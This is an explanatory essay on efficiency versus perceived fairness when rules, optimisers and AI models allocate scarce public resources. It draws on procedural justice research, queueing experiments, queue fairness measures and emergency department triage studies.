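# Perceived Fairness and Measured Efficiency When AI Allocates Scarce Public Resources

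## Efficiency, fairness and the feeling of being treated fairly

Public bodies often have fewer hospital beds, donor kidneys, subsidised flats or convenient school hours than people who want them, so they must decide who gets one and when. An allocator is any rule, score, optimiser or learned model that makes or recommends that decision. The allocator that serves the most people, or wastes the least, is often not the one that those waiting consider fair.

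Suppose a benefits office has one clerk and five people waiting. The woman at the front has a complicated case that takes forty minutes, and the four people behind her need five minutes each. If the clerk serves them in order of arrival, they wait 0, 40, 45, 50 and 55 minutes, an average of 38. If the clerk takes the short cases first, the average drops to 10, but the woman waits twenty minutes instead of none and watches four people who came after her being served before her. She may well think this outrageous, even though it greatly improves the office's statistics.

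How much of that gain, if any, should the office give up so that the people in line feel fairly treated?

### What the words mean

Measured efficiency is an aggregate that the operator can count, such as people served per hour, average wait, cost, or organs used. It does not include the woman's annoyance, because nobody records it.

Distributive fairness is fairness in who gets what. Procedural fairness is fairness in how the decision was made: whether the same rule applied to everyone, whether applicants could put their case, whether they got reasons, and whether anyone could correct a mistake. Perceived fairness is how fairly people believe the allocator treated them, as shown by what they say or do. It can differ from both distributive and procedural fairness.

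This distinction is easy to miss in the research literature. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler describes procedural justice as the study of people's subjective evaluations of procedures, which is perceived fairness applied to procedures. Computer scientists tend to treat fairness as a property of an algorithm's outputs, such as equal selection rates across groups. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can pass such a test and still seem unjust, partly because people judge their own, often mistaken, picture of how it works. They offer a framework but no data so far, so their work supports the distinction but doesn't show how often formal and perceived fairness diverge.

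Formal measures of fairness can also give different results for the same allocation. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) presented laboratory participants with an imaginary employment agency that uses predictions to allocate places in a job-coaching programme. The agency's model selected 88% of white jobseekers and 67% of Black jobseekers, a gap of 21 percentage points. Its predictions were correct for 77% and 72% respectively, a gap of 5 points. Participants who first worked through a framework about benefit and desert chose different measures of fairness from those who had no such guidance.

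Crossing fairness with the feeling of it gives four combinations.

| | Felt fair | Felt unfair |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair** | A public draw among people with equal claims, which the losers accept | A nurse takes a sicker patient first, and the others see only a latecomer going in |
| **Unfair** | A hearing that cannot affect the result leaves the applicant content | A clerk serves friends first while the line looks on |

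The rows require a standard that is not based on feelings, and people can disagree about that standard. Different public services belong in different cells. Emergency triage tends towards the upper right, while a clinic whose patients cannot compare their waits may fit in the lower left.

The lower-left cell is the least familiar. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the psychology of procedure, MacCoun (2005) recounts a settlement conference at which the lawyers had agreed on terms without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer feared that she would refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, sat her on the witness chair in an empty courtroom and listened to her story, and she accepted the terms. The account doesn't show that the terms were bad, but the hearing played no part in setting them. Whether this kind of contentment deserves any moral weight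 is a separate question.

### Principles for deciding who comes first

Allocation by arrival order (first come, first served) gives the next place to whoever joined the line earliest. Allocation by need gives it to the person who is worst off, such as the sickest patient. Allocation by expected benefit gives it to the person it would help most, who may be less sick. A lottery gives everyone with a claim the same chance. Group shares reserve a fixed part of the supply for each group, so no group goes without.

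Serving people in order of arrival is the most intuitive rule, but it may have the weakest moral basis. In *First Come, First Served?*, John and Millum argue that waiting time has no moral significance in itself, but they defend its use on other grounds. They argue that where a sufficiently just queue already exists, people have a duty of fairness not to cut in. They also argue that when candidates are in relevantly similar circumstances, serving them by waiting time is efficient and nearly as fair as an equal lottery, since who came first is largely luck. The five cases at the benefits office do not meet this last condition because they differ in the respect that matters to the clerk.

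Allocating by need also differs from allocating by expected benefit. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that homelessness services often have a policy of putting the most vulnerable households first, while managers judge staff on outcomes that favour the households that would gain most.

An allocator that ranks people usually does so by a priority score, a number for each applicant, and the cut-off is the point in the ranking where the resource runs out. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare strict ranking of categories with group shares. Under ranking, everyone above the cut-off category gets a place, everyone below it gets nothing, and members of the cut-off category have an equal chance at what remains. That chance is the number of places left over divided by the size of the category. Take 100 applicants,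 of whom 20 are urgent, 30 serious and 50 moderate, and let the shares be 40%, 30% and 30% of the supply. Each applicant's chance is then:

| Rule and supply | Urgent | Serious | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, 40 places | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Ranking, 21 places | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Shares, 40 places | 80% | 40% | 24% |
| Shares, 21 places | 42% | 21% | 13% |

When the supply falls from 40 places to 21, ranking raises the urgent applicant's advantage over the serious one from one and a half times to thirty times. Under shares, it stays at two to one. Ranking also makes the outcome for people in the cut-off category depend on how many applicants rank above them. With 40 places, each additional urgent applicant takes a thirtieth of a place from every serious applicant, while additional serious applicants don't affect the urgent ones. Moon and Guha prove that the ratio can grow without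 limit as resources shrink, and they argue that prioritisation can therefore intensify people's sense of inequality. They infer that effect from the ratio, and confirming it would require asking people in the serious category. Shares, however, leave more than half of the urgent applicants with nothing when there are 21 places.

### Why people care how a decision came about

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker opened this field in the 1970s with experiments on disputes. They distinguished decision control, which is power over the final result, from process control, which is power over what evidence and argument the decider hears. As MacCoun describes the work, they asked American students to imagine conflicts and several ways of settling them, described without words such as "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority thought the fairest method was the one in which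 a third party decides after advocates for each side have argued, which gives the parties process control but not decision control. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people want a say because it improves their chances of a good result. Someone on a kidney waiting list can't have decision control, but could have some process control, such as a chance to add a fact that the form left out.

Gerald Leventhal, in 1980, set out six criteria for a fair procedure, which Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), summarises:

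- consistency, meaning similar treatment across people and over time
- suppression of bias, including favouritism
- accuracy, meaning decisions of objectively high quality
- correctability, meaning some way to undo a wrong decision
- representation of the people whom the decision affects
- ethicality, meaning conformity with general standards of fairness and morality

Only the representation criterion overlaps with Thibaut and Walker. A well-built allocator could meet several of the other criteria without a hearing.

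Tyler analysed interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Judgements of fairness, mostly about procedure, explained on average 24% of the variation in satisfaction and in views of the authorities that other factors left unexplained. Those other factors, chiefly outcome favourability (whether the person had gained or lost) and comparisons with what the person had expected, added about 1% once fairness judgements were accounted for. The strongest influence on judgements of procedure was how hard the officials seemed to have tried to be fair. The data are correlational, as Tyler notes, and people pleased with an encounter may rate everything about it favourably.

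Consistency had ranked first in earlier studies but hardly mattered in Chicago. Tyler suggests this was because residents had nothing to compare their treatment with, since a speeding stop is so unlike a neighbour's call about noise. Consistency mattered more to people whose outcome was bad. In a waiting room, everyone can see who goes in and most people want the same thing, so consistency would probably matter much more there than it did in Chicago.

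Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind argue that people accept decisions that go against them when the procedure gives them evidence of their standing in the group. People look for neutrality, a decider they can trust, and respect, and they read these as signs that the group values them. In studies that included American and Japanese students, Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) found that having a say appeared to affect how fair a procedure seemed through these relational judgements. The fairness of the procedure matters most to people who lose out, and there are many of them when a resource is scarce. According to MacCoun, Brockner and Wiesenfeld's *An integrative framework* (1996) found across 45 studies that procedural fairness typically has a larger effect when the outcome is poor than when it is good.

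Some of the evidence covers people's behaviour as well as their opinions. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to reduce congestion in its courts by sending small motor-accident claims to quick, non-binding arbitration. MacCoun, who helped to evaluate the programme, reports that cases took longer to finish. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% because litigants who would have settled now chose a hearing, and they rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning. The programme failed on measured efficiency, but its users evidently wanted the hearings it offered.

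The effect has limits. In a Californian survey that MacCoun also reviews, trust and fair treatment strongly predicted whether people said they accepted a decision, with coefficients of .46 and .32, compared with .09 for the fairness of the outcome. For a direct measure of compliance, the coefficients for trust, fair treatment and outcome fairness were only .12, .06 and .07. Laboratory work has also found that having a say matters less to people once they know what others received. Courteous treatment and a complaints form may therefore not be enough to settle disputes over a waiting line when everyone can see the outcomes.

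### Four kinds of allocator

A fixed points score adds up answers to set questions, using weights that somebody chose in advance. One example is the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability questionnaire that communities used for many years to rank homeless households. It is barely AI, but newer systems are candidates for the same job. An applicant who has the form and the weights can calculate her own score and dispute an answer, but she cannot work out the cut-off because it depends on other people's scores and how many flats come free.

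A mathematical optimiser searches for the complete allocation that best meets a stated objective, such as the lowest total cost, within set constraints. The operator can publish the objective in one line, but individuals have no scores to inspect, and a school may get an early start time because of the bus routes of schools across town. The operator can truthfully tell a parent that this schedule had the lowest total cost, but that explains little about why their child's school starts early.

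A trained predictor uses past records to estimate a future result, such as whether a jobseeker will find work after coaching. In Kandul and colleagues' scenario, a coaching place costs $10,000 and a year of unemployment benefit costs $75,000, so a place pays for itself once the chance of success passes about 13%. The jobseeker learns only whether she got in. She may be able to check the facts about herself, but how much each fact counts is based on other people's histories. If the agency turns her down, nobody finds out whether the coaching would have worked.

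A language model reads a description of each case and says in words who should come first. *Can LLMs Rank?* tested this on records of homeless households in St. Louis and of emergency patients, asking models to choose between two cases at a time and then combining the choices into a ranking. Such choices can run in a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The coefficient of consistency measures this as

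ζ = 1 − T / T_max

where T is the number of circular triples and T_max the largest number possible. For long lists it approaches 1 − 4r, with r the share of all triples that are circular, so a model that goes round in a circle on one triple in ten scores about 0.6. The method for combining choices still returns a tidy list, and someone's place on it then depends on how the method happened to break the circles. Repeating the exercise and comparing the two lists is a separate check. Of the three models that Pokharel and colleagues tried, a Llama model had the fewest circles on all four datasets, while a Qwen model, usually the worst on circles, gave the most stable list from run to run. These were small open models, far behind the strongest systems of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what larger ones would do. The two checks apply to any of them.

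An applicant gets a rank and perhaps a fluent paragraph of reasons, neither of which shows that another run of the model might have placed her lower. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared language-model rankings of homeless households with two standard scoring methods and with the decisions service providers made, and concluded that the results cast serious doubt on replacing caseworkers.

Explaining a decision can make people feel more fairly treated, but it doesn't always. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which clear, individual reasons raised perceived fairness for both human and automated decisions and narrowed the gap between them. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2021 review by Starke, Baleis and colleagues, includes a study in which perceived fairness rose when an explanation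 showed people that a distribution was equal and fell when it showed them that the distribution was uneven. If the clerk in the benefits office explains the shortest-first rule to the woman at the front, she learns that the office has a reason, but also that a complicated case will always go last.

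## Waiting lines: why being overtaken angers people

Under the shortest-first rule, the woman at the front of the line in the benefits office could resent either her twenty-minute wait or the four later arrivals who overtake her. When one person overtakes another, the queueing literature calls it a slip for the person passed and a skip for the person passing, so she has four slips and each of the others has one skip. Researchers have tried to find out whether people in lines mind the slips or the length of the wait.

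### Larson's airport and fast-food cases

In the best-known story in the field, told in *Perspectives on Queues* (Larson, 1987), passengers at Houston airport walked for one minute from the plane to the baggage hall, stood for seven minutes until their bags came, and complained. The airport then lengthened the walk to six minutes, and the complaints almost ended. If the bags still took eight minutes to arrive, passengers got home no sooner, but they stood waiting for about two minutes instead of seven.

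One explanation is that walking doesn't feel like waiting. Passengers with only hand luggage could presumably go straight to the taxis, so those with suitcases may also have resented standing there while others from their flight left first. We can't tell from the story how much each explanation matters.

Larson's comparison of fast-food restaurants is more directly about the order of service. Some restaurants had one line for all the tills, and others had a separate line for each. Customers were happier with the single line, even where they waited longer. A single line lets people reach a till in the order they joined, whereas with separate lines someone who joined later can get there first if their line moves faster.

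Both cases are second-hand anecdotes without a control group. Larson, an operations researcher at MIT, called his paper "speculative" and asked readers to send him their thoughts. He defined social injustice in a queue as any breach of first in, first out, which would make every emergency department unjust. But the psychologist Nick Haslam says in Pursuit's *Now we know* that someone with a cut hand generally doesn't mind if someone with a broken leg goes first.

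In *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, Maister (1985) offered managers a list of propositions about how people experience waiting. One was that occupied time feels shorter than unoccupied time. When a hotel hung mirrors beside its lifts, complaints fell even though the lifts were no faster. Another was that explained waits feel shorter than unexplained ones, although Efrat-Treister, Moriah and Rafaeli, in *The effect of waiting on aggressive tendencies toward emergency department staff*, found that information given to people waiting in a hospital can also backfire. Maister also proposed that unfair waits feel longer than equitable ones. He supported his propositions with anecdotes and meant them for others to test.

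Maister also noticed that people accept some departures from arrival order and resent others. Supermarket shoppers accept an express lane for small baskets, but diners often resent it when a restaurant seats a couple ahead of a larger party that came first because the free table has two chairs. Maister argues that the seating rule clearly serves the restaurant, while diners have trouble seeing why it is fair. Express lanes also have the advantage of a posted rule, and most shoppers sometimes buy few enough items to use them.

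### Experiments on order and waiting time

Rafaeli, Barron and Haber (2002), in *The Effects of Queue Structure on Attitudes*, compared single and separate lines in an experiment. They recruited students in Israel for a paid study and made them wait about twelve minutes for it to begin. Each participant clicked to move their own coloured icon forward among simulated customers on a computer screen. Some participants saw one line feeding six service points, and others saw six separate lines. The analysis covered the 134 people who felt they had really been waiting in line.

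On a scale of one to seven, participants rated the single line 6.10 for fairness and the separate lines 4.58, although people in the single line waited on average seven seconds longer. Of the 69 participants in separate lines, 33 saw a later arrival reach a service point before them, and they gave an average rating of 4.14. The other 36 did not, but still gave an average of only 4.99. Ratings were therefore more than a point lower when the layout merely permitted overtaking, and almost another point lower when overtaking occurred. Rafaeli and colleagues suggest that people carry over worries from earlier lines.

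However, the participants did not find the separate lines more unpleasant. Halfway through the wait, they rated pleasantness at an average of 2.74 out of seven in the separate lines and 2.90 in the single line, a difference too small to be meaningful. People can evidently judge an arrangement less fair without feeling much worse in it, so a low fairness rating is weak evidence of anger.

Some people also object to intrusions that do not affect their own place in line. For *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) asked fans of the rock group who were waiting overnight for good floor places how they would react to various kinds of pushing in. The researchers surveyed 238 fans in Philadelphia and 206 in Atlanta, according to Jarrett's *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* (2008). In both cities, fans said that a person who pushed in behind them would upset them as much as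 one who pushed in ahead. They were more forgiving of a "friend" for whom others had saved a place than of an apparent stranger.

This may be partly self-interested, since the researchers point out that any breach could make the whole line break down, and the fan could then lose their own place. The fans were also predicting their reactions to an imagined intruder. In the 1980s, Stanley Milgram and colleagues sent people to push into 129 real lines in New York. As Jarrett recounts, people in those lines were far more likely to react to an intruder directly in front of them than to one several places ahead, though either would have delayed them equally. In both studies, the time lost was a poor predictor of the reaction, although the New Yorkers tolerated many intrusions that the fans said they would mind.

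Serving people strictly in order of arrival doesn't remove every complaint. In *Consumers’ Waiting in Queues*, Zhou and Soman (2008) call serving people in the order they arrived first-order justice, and making everyone wait about equally long second-order justice. An office can achieve the first without the second. If it clears a backlog on Friday, people who applied on Monday and Thursday may all get their answers that day, in the right order but after very different waits.

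In their first study, 60 students in Hong Kong imagined applying for a business licence and receiving it after four weeks. The office handled applications in order of arrival. Some students then read that a friend who applied later had also waited four weeks, while others read that the friend had waited only one. Fairness ratings, out of nine, were 7.13 when the friend waited four weeks and 3.33 when the friend waited one. The friend's quick licence had not delayed anyone, but participants may have inferred from it that a licence normally takes a week, in which case they were reacting to bad service.

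The second study dealt with this by telling everyone that a licence could take from 5 to 40 days. Eighty American students imagined waiting 31 days. A classmate, Gary, always applied later and always waited less, but he received his licence either four days after the participant or three days before. Average satisfaction, out of nine, was as follows:

| | Gary waited 10 days less | Gary waited 24 days less |
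|---|---|---|
| Gary got his licence after the participant | 6.05 | 4.55 |
| Gary got his licence before the participant | 2.85 | 2.70 |

Being overtaken by Gary lowered satisfaction far more than waiting longer than he did. How much longer participants waited affected their satisfaction only when Gary had not jumped ahead. Zhou and Soman conclude that people check the order first and compare waiting times only if the order is right. Another explanation is that participants whom Gary overtook may already have been so dissatisfied that a larger difference in waiting time could hardly lower their ratings further.

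The third study examined whom people blame. Seventy-four students in Hong Kong imagined waiting 45 minutes for a restaurant table and then being seated at the same time as two other couples. When the tables came free because diners left, the average fairness rating was about 4.5 out of nine, whether the other couples had waited 45 minutes or not at all. When the restaurant opened an extra seating area, the rating was 5.58 if the others had waited as long and 3.39 if they had just walked in. An efficient operator ought to open more space, but participants held it against the restaurant when latecomers shared the benefit.

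The operator is always responsible for the order an allocator produces. When a score or an optimiser puts someone behind a later applicant, that person can't attribute it to a bad night, as a restaurant customer might.

*Not All Lines Are Skipped Equally* (Althenayyan, Ülkü and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments comparing two ways of paying to avoid a wait. A customer can hire a line-sitter, who stands in line until the customer takes over the place, or pay for an express line. Participants were more satisfied when they encountered a line-sitter than an express customer, even though their own wait was the same, and they considered the express line less fair. The line-sitter's advantage disappeared when one sitter held a place for more than one client.

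Since money changes hands in both arrangements, payment alone can't explain the difference. A line-sitter who has already waited swaps places with one client, so the line stays the same length. An express customer adds a person ahead of everyone else, and nobody has waited on that customer's behalf. An urgent case enters a public waiting list in the same way. People may well resent urgent cases less, since most accept urgency as a reason for going first and often don't accept a fee, but these experiments did not include urgent cases.

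People waiting in line are affected by how many others are behind them as well as how many are ahead. Zhou and Soman (2003), in *Looking Back*, found that participants with more people behind them were in a better mood and less likely to leave, even though the people behind had no effect on the wait. Buell (2017), in *Last Place Aversion in Queues*, observed customers at a grocery store and ran four online studies with virtual lines. People in last place were less satisfied and more likely to switch lines or give up. Switching tended to lengthen their wait, and they gave up when staying would have benefited them most.

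These feelings can change measured efficiency. In a further experiment with pairs of lines, Buell reduced the effects of being last, and fewer people gave up, so the same service capacity could serve more people. Feelings can also affect the speed of service. In Ülkü, Hydock and Cui's experiments in *Social Queues (Cues)* (2022), customers hurried when others were waiting, which somewhat reduced their own enjoyment. Customers who had waited themselves hurried less and thought it fair that others should wait too.

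### One line, two rules

Three people, A, B and C, join a line in that order, seconds apart, and one clerk serves them. A needs 10 minutes, B needs 2 and C needs 3. Under first come, first served, they wait 0, 10 and 12 minutes, an average of 7.3 minutes. Under shortest job first, the clerk serves B, then C, then A. A waits 5 minutes, B waits 0 and C waits 2, so the average drops to 2.3 minutes. The clerk finishes at minute 15 either way.

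Shortest job first clearly gives a shorter average wait, but it lets B and C overtake A. First come, first served produces no overtaking, so it is the more just rule by the standard in Larson's paper.

But B could fairly complain about the arrival order, which makes her spend twelve minutes in the office for a two-minute question. Engineers measure this with slowdown, the total time a person spends in the system divided by the time their service takes. Under first come, first served, slowdown is 10 / 10 = 1 for A, 12 / 2 = 6 for B and 15 / 3 = 5 for C. Under shortest job first, it is 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 1.7 for C. If fairness means waiting in proportion to what one asks for, shortest job first is much fairer, even though it involves two overtakings.

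Another traditional measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. According to Raz, Avi-Itzhak and Levy, in *Locality of Reference and the Use of Sojourn Time Variance for Measuring Queue Unfairness*, queueing theorists have long used the variance of people's times, openly or tacitly, as an indication of fairness. They have used both waiting time and total time in the system, which rank the two policies differently in this example. Shortest job first has the lower variance of waiting time, 4.2 against 27.6 for first come, first served. But it has the higher variance of total time, 30.9 against 4.2, because A leaves at minute 15 and B at minute 2.

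Raz and colleagues object instead that such a variance mixes busy periods with quiet ones. If people wait an hour on a crowded Monday and are served at once on a quiet Tuesday, the variance is large even though the clerk treated nobody unfairly.

### The equal-share measure

David Raz, Hanoch Levy and Benjamin Avi-Itzhak proposed another approach in *A resource-allocation queueing fairness measure* (2004). They wanted a measure that accounts for both how long a person has been in line and how much service the person needs. Their principle is that at every moment, everyone present deserves an equal share of the available service, so when three people are present, each deserves a third of the clerk's service.

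A person's discrimination, as they call it, is the service received minus these equal shares added up over the person's whole stay. For one clerk who never pauses while anyone is present, that is

D = s − ∫ dt / N(t)

where s is the service time the person needs, N(t) is the number of people present at time t, and the integral runs from the person's arrival to departure. A positive D means that the person got more than an equal share, and a negative D means less.

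Take C under first come, first served. For the first 10 minutes there are three people present, so C deserves 10 / 3 = 3.3 minutes of service. For the next 2 minutes there are two people, which adds 1 minute. For the last 3 minutes C is alone, which adds 3. C's equal share comes to 7.3 minutes, C received 3, and the difference is −4.3. The same sum for everyone gives:

| | Service received | Equal share, arrival order | Difference | Equal share, shortest first | Difference |
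|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.3 | +6.7 | 12.2 | −2.2 |
| B | 2 | 4.3 | −2.3 | 0.7 | +1.3 |
| C | 3 | 7.3 | −4.3 | 2.2 | +0.8 |

The differences add up to zero under either rule, because whatever one person gets beyond an equal share comes out of the others' shares. Raz, Levy and Avi-Itzhak score the whole system by the variance of the differences, which here is the average of their squares. The variance is (6.7² + 2.3² + 4.3²) / 3, or about 22.9, for first come, first served, and about 2.4 for shortest job first. By this measure too, the rule under which B and C overtake A is far fairer.

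A clerk could reduce the variance to zero by serving everyone at once at a fraction of her speed, as a computer divides its processor among programs. B would then leave at minute 6, C at minute 8 and A at minute 15. The average time in the office would be 9.7 minutes, compared with 12.3 in arrival order and 7.3 with the shortest job first. A would leave at the same time as under shortest job first, but would have part of the clerk's attention from the start.

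The result for short jobs extends beyond the example. In *Class Treatment in Queueing Systems*, Raz, Levy and Avi-Itzhak (2008) prove that if an operator chooses whom to serve next without regard to service time, and doesn't interrupt anyone, people with longer jobs score at least as well on the measure as people with shorter ones. They see this as a fairness reason to let short jobs go first, in addition to the usual reason of speed. In their numerical tests with two classes of customer, priority for short jobs was fairer than arrival order in many cases but not all.

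They also show that equal averages between groups can hide unequal treatment within them. Suppose people arrive in pairs, one from each of two groups, and each needs one minute of the clerk's time. If the clerk serves each group's member first in half the pairs, both groups get an equal share on average. Yet in every pair, the person served first gets half a minute more than an equal share and the other gets half a minute less. A low variance across the whole system partly protects large groups, but a small group can still do badly.

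The measure may not describe what people in a line feel. The paper that introduced it justifies it partly by citing evidence that customers care about fairness as much as about delay, and its references include the experiments of Rafaeli and colleagues. Yet in the three-person line, the measure favours shortest job first because the variance is small, although those experiments suggest people would dislike that rule and A would probably be furious. Under arrival order, A receives 6.7 minutes more than an equal share, but B and C would probably not begrudge it because they came later.

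The main reason is that the measure depends on how long people have been present, not on the order in which they arrived. If A, B and C each needed five minutes and had joined the line within the same few seconds, the variance would be practically the same whatever order the clerk served them in, even if C went first. Someone who had waited an hour while the clerk served others would have a claim to go next, but arriving a few seconds earlier counts for almost nothing, although in a real line it decides whose turn it is.

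All these measures also leave out how badly each person needs the service. If A had come about an eviction due that afternoon and B about a change of address, the figures in the table would be the same. The principle of equal shares is meant for people who are equally needy. In a later survey, *Quantifying Fairness in Queuing Systems* (2008), Avi-Itzhak, Levy and Raz distinguish fairness of the queue from fairness at large.

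The queueing measures are therefore competing definitions of distributive fairness, and an operator who chooses one to report is favoring either A or B. Counting slips comes closest to measuring what people objected to in the experiments. But a raw count treats a priority that people accept, such as the express lane, the same as a clerk serving friends first. An alternative is to count only the overtakings that the office's stated rule does not explain, but any rule, even an unjust one, would then pass if the office applied it consistently.

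### Waits of months that nobody can see

A person waiting for a subsidised flat or an operation has no visible line, so she doesn't know who is ahead of her and can't see anyone overtake her. Several findings from visible lines suggest that this would make her calmer. Buell found that being last stopped affecting people's behaviour when they could not see that they were last. Ülkü and colleagues found that customers hurried less for those waiting when something blocked the view between them. Maister noted that airlines put first-class check-in out of other passengers' sight for this reason. The Chicago residents in Tyler's study, who had little to compare their treatment with, gave consistency almost no weight.

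The licence studies, however, suggest that people also resent being overtaken during long waits they cannot observe. Participants imagined waiting about a month for an office they could not see into, and still resented a later applicant who had done better. But the researchers had told them about that applicant. In real life, people would seldom hear such news, and it would come from a neighbour or a newspaper. So the resentment probably does carry over to long, unseen waits, but only for those who find out, and they may feel it all at once when they do.

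People who are overtaken are likely to have incomplete information about why. The woman in the benefits office can see that the man who went ahead of her had one form to hand in, but an applicant who has waited fourteen months for a flat and hears that a neighbour got one after eight does not learn the reason. The neighbour may have a disabled child, or there may have been a mistake, and she cannot tell whether the overtaking was justified. Participants in Rafaeli and colleagues' separate lines gave lower ratings to an arrangement that allowed overtaking, even when nobody was overtaken. Applicants who know that an office can reorder its list might react the same way, though nobody in that experiment had more than twelve minutes at stake.

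She also lacks most of the signs that people in ordinary lines use to judge their progress. INFORMS's *New Study Reveals People Judge Lines by What’s Ahead* (2026), a release from the professional society for operations research, describes findings that the burden of queueing depends on the length of the line, the speed of service, the wait so far and the time remaining. On a hidden list, the wait so far is often the only one of these that an applicant knows, and it gets longer every month.

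It is harder to say how strongly people would react. The real waits in these studies ranged from minutes in a shop to a night outside a stadium, and the month-long waits were hypothetical. Losing a dinner or a place near the stage also matters much less than losing a home or a kidney. These differences could make people on serious waiting lists angrier about being overtaken, or more willing to let someone in greater need go first.

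## Emergency departments: the sickest first, in view of everyone else

People in an emergency department wait in one room, and staff routinely take later arrivals first. Few people would dispute that the sickest patient should go first, but someone who sees a later arrival taken ahead of them usually can't tell whether that person is sicker.

### How triage sets the order

In American hospitals, a triage nurse sees each walk-in patient shortly after arrival, measures vital signs, records the main complaint and assigns an urgency level. Most departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (cardiac arrest, for example) to 5 (a prescription refill). When a bed comes free, staff are supposed to give it to the patient with the most urgent level. If several patients share that level, the one who arrived first gets it.

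Sangal, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care*, illustrate the rule with six patients:

| In order of arrival | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage level | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Turn under the rule | 3rd | 5th | 4th | 6th | 1st | 2nd |

E and F each overtake four people, and C overtakes B. Of the fifteen possible pairs of patients, nine go in reverse order of arrival. In strict arrival order, the two sickest people would go last. A can't work out how long the wait will be, because every new arrival at level 1 or 2 pushes A further back.

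### What makes patients leave

Some patients give up waiting and go home. In *Waiting Patiently*, a working paper, Batt and Terwiesch (2013) studied why, using the electronic records of about 180,000 visits to a large urban teaching hospital between 2009 and 2011. The hospital had a single waiting room and posted notices explaining that it did not serve people in order of arrival. Staff generally didn't tell patients their own triage level, and patients couldn't see anyone else's.

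The study covered patients who came in on their own, not by ambulance. If patients didn't answer after three calls, the hospital recorded them as having left. A separate fast track, with its own beds and nurse practitioners, took most of the minor cases during the day.

| Triage level | Average wait (hours) | Left before treatment | Went to the fast track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7% | 2% |
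| 3 | 1.9 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 4.7% | 68% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 7.4% | 67% |

Batt and Terwiesch estimated how a patient's chance of leaving depended on the wait they faced and what they could see in the room, controlling for age, sex, insurance, pain and time of arrival. The hospital didn't know how long the people who left would have waited, so the researchers estimated each of their waits by averaging those of the patients who arrived just before and just after them and stayed.

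In the 2015 journal version of *Waiting Patiently*, seeing one more person in the queue raised the chance of leaving by the same amount as waiting 25 more minutes, and one more arrival raised it by the same amount as waiting 5 more minutes. The working paper's estimates were 15 and 9 minutes, so the figures evidently depend a good deal on the details of the analysis.

The working paper concentrates on level 3, the largest group. A level 3 patient who faced a wait of about 77 minutes had a 2% predicted chance of leaving if the waiting room was almost empty on arrival, and a 19% chance if it held 25 people. Some of this difference may be the effect of waiting, because full rooms and long waits tend to go together and the estimated waits could easily be wrong by half an hour. Reacting to a crowd is also reasonable for someone who has no better way to judge the wait, and it needn't involve a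 sense of unfairness.

The results on overtaking bear more directly on fairness. Batt and Terwiesch suppose that a patient repeatedly asks whether treatment is still worth the remaining wait, and leaves when

value of treatment − (cost per minute of waiting × minutes still to wait)

is no longer positive. Being overtaken could matter in two ways. It may suggest that more minutes remain, or, if it seems unfair, it may make each minute more unpleasant.

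Among level 3 patients who faced a wait of over an hour, the chance of leaving changed as follows:

- When someone who had arrived earlier went in for treatment, it fell by 0.6 percentage points.
- When a later arrival went in, it did not change measurably.
- When a sicker patient arrived, it rose by about one point, but the arrival of a less sick patient had no detectable effect.

Batt and Terwiesch also separated the later arrivals who went in by how sick they were. When a sicker latecomer went in, level 3 patients became less likely to leave, by about as much as when someone who had arrived before them went in. When the latecomer was equally sick or less sick, there was no clear effect. Patients at the other levels did not react clearly to either kind of overtaking.

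These reactions seem to reflect how long patients expected to wait more than indignation. When a sicker patient arrives, the others can expect a longer wait because she will be seen first. Once she goes in, they have one fewer person ahead of them. If resentment made people leave, they should have left more often when someone less sick was seen before them, but the data show no such increase. Some may well have been furious but stayed because they needed a doctor.

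Patients also judged one another's condition surprisingly well, since they reacted differently to sicker and less sick people without knowing anyone's triage level. Level 4 patients were an exception and responded about equally to higher- and lower-priority patients.

### The cost of leaving, and who pays it

Hospitals count the emergency patients who leave without seeing a doctor. *Factors Associated with Patients Leaving Without Being Seen* (Odorizzi, Blais-Amyot and colleagues, 2025) reports 15,473 such cases in 170,536 visits to an Ottawa hospital over two years, which is 9.1% of visits, or about 21 people a day. The odds that a patient would leave rose by 16.9% for every five people already waiting when that patient arrived.

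Patients with the least urgent problems left most often, at 13.5%. But 7% of those at the second most urgent level also left, as did 9.1% of people whose chest pain had features of a heart problem. The researchers didn't follow these patients afterwards, so the harm is unknown.

If people leave because the order of treatment looks unfair, the department loses measured efficiency as well as goodwill, because it treats fewer of the people who came for help. Some of those who leave, such as someone with a mild cold, may be better off at home. Batt and Terwiesch deliberately don't say how many departures would be ideal, because that depends on what the hospital is trying to achieve.

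Patients who stay also have opinions about the order in which people are seen. In *Patients’ time perception in the waiting room of an ambulatory emergency unit*, Spechbach, Rochat and colleagues (2019) surveyed 509 patients in Geneva, nearly all with less urgent problems, and compared their answers with their actual waits. Patients who thought staff had judged their urgency correctly had over five times the odds of calling the wait very short, compared with patients who had no opinion. Those who did not feel forgotten had three times the odds. The actual length of the wait also mattered, but patients with the same wait could experience it very differently.

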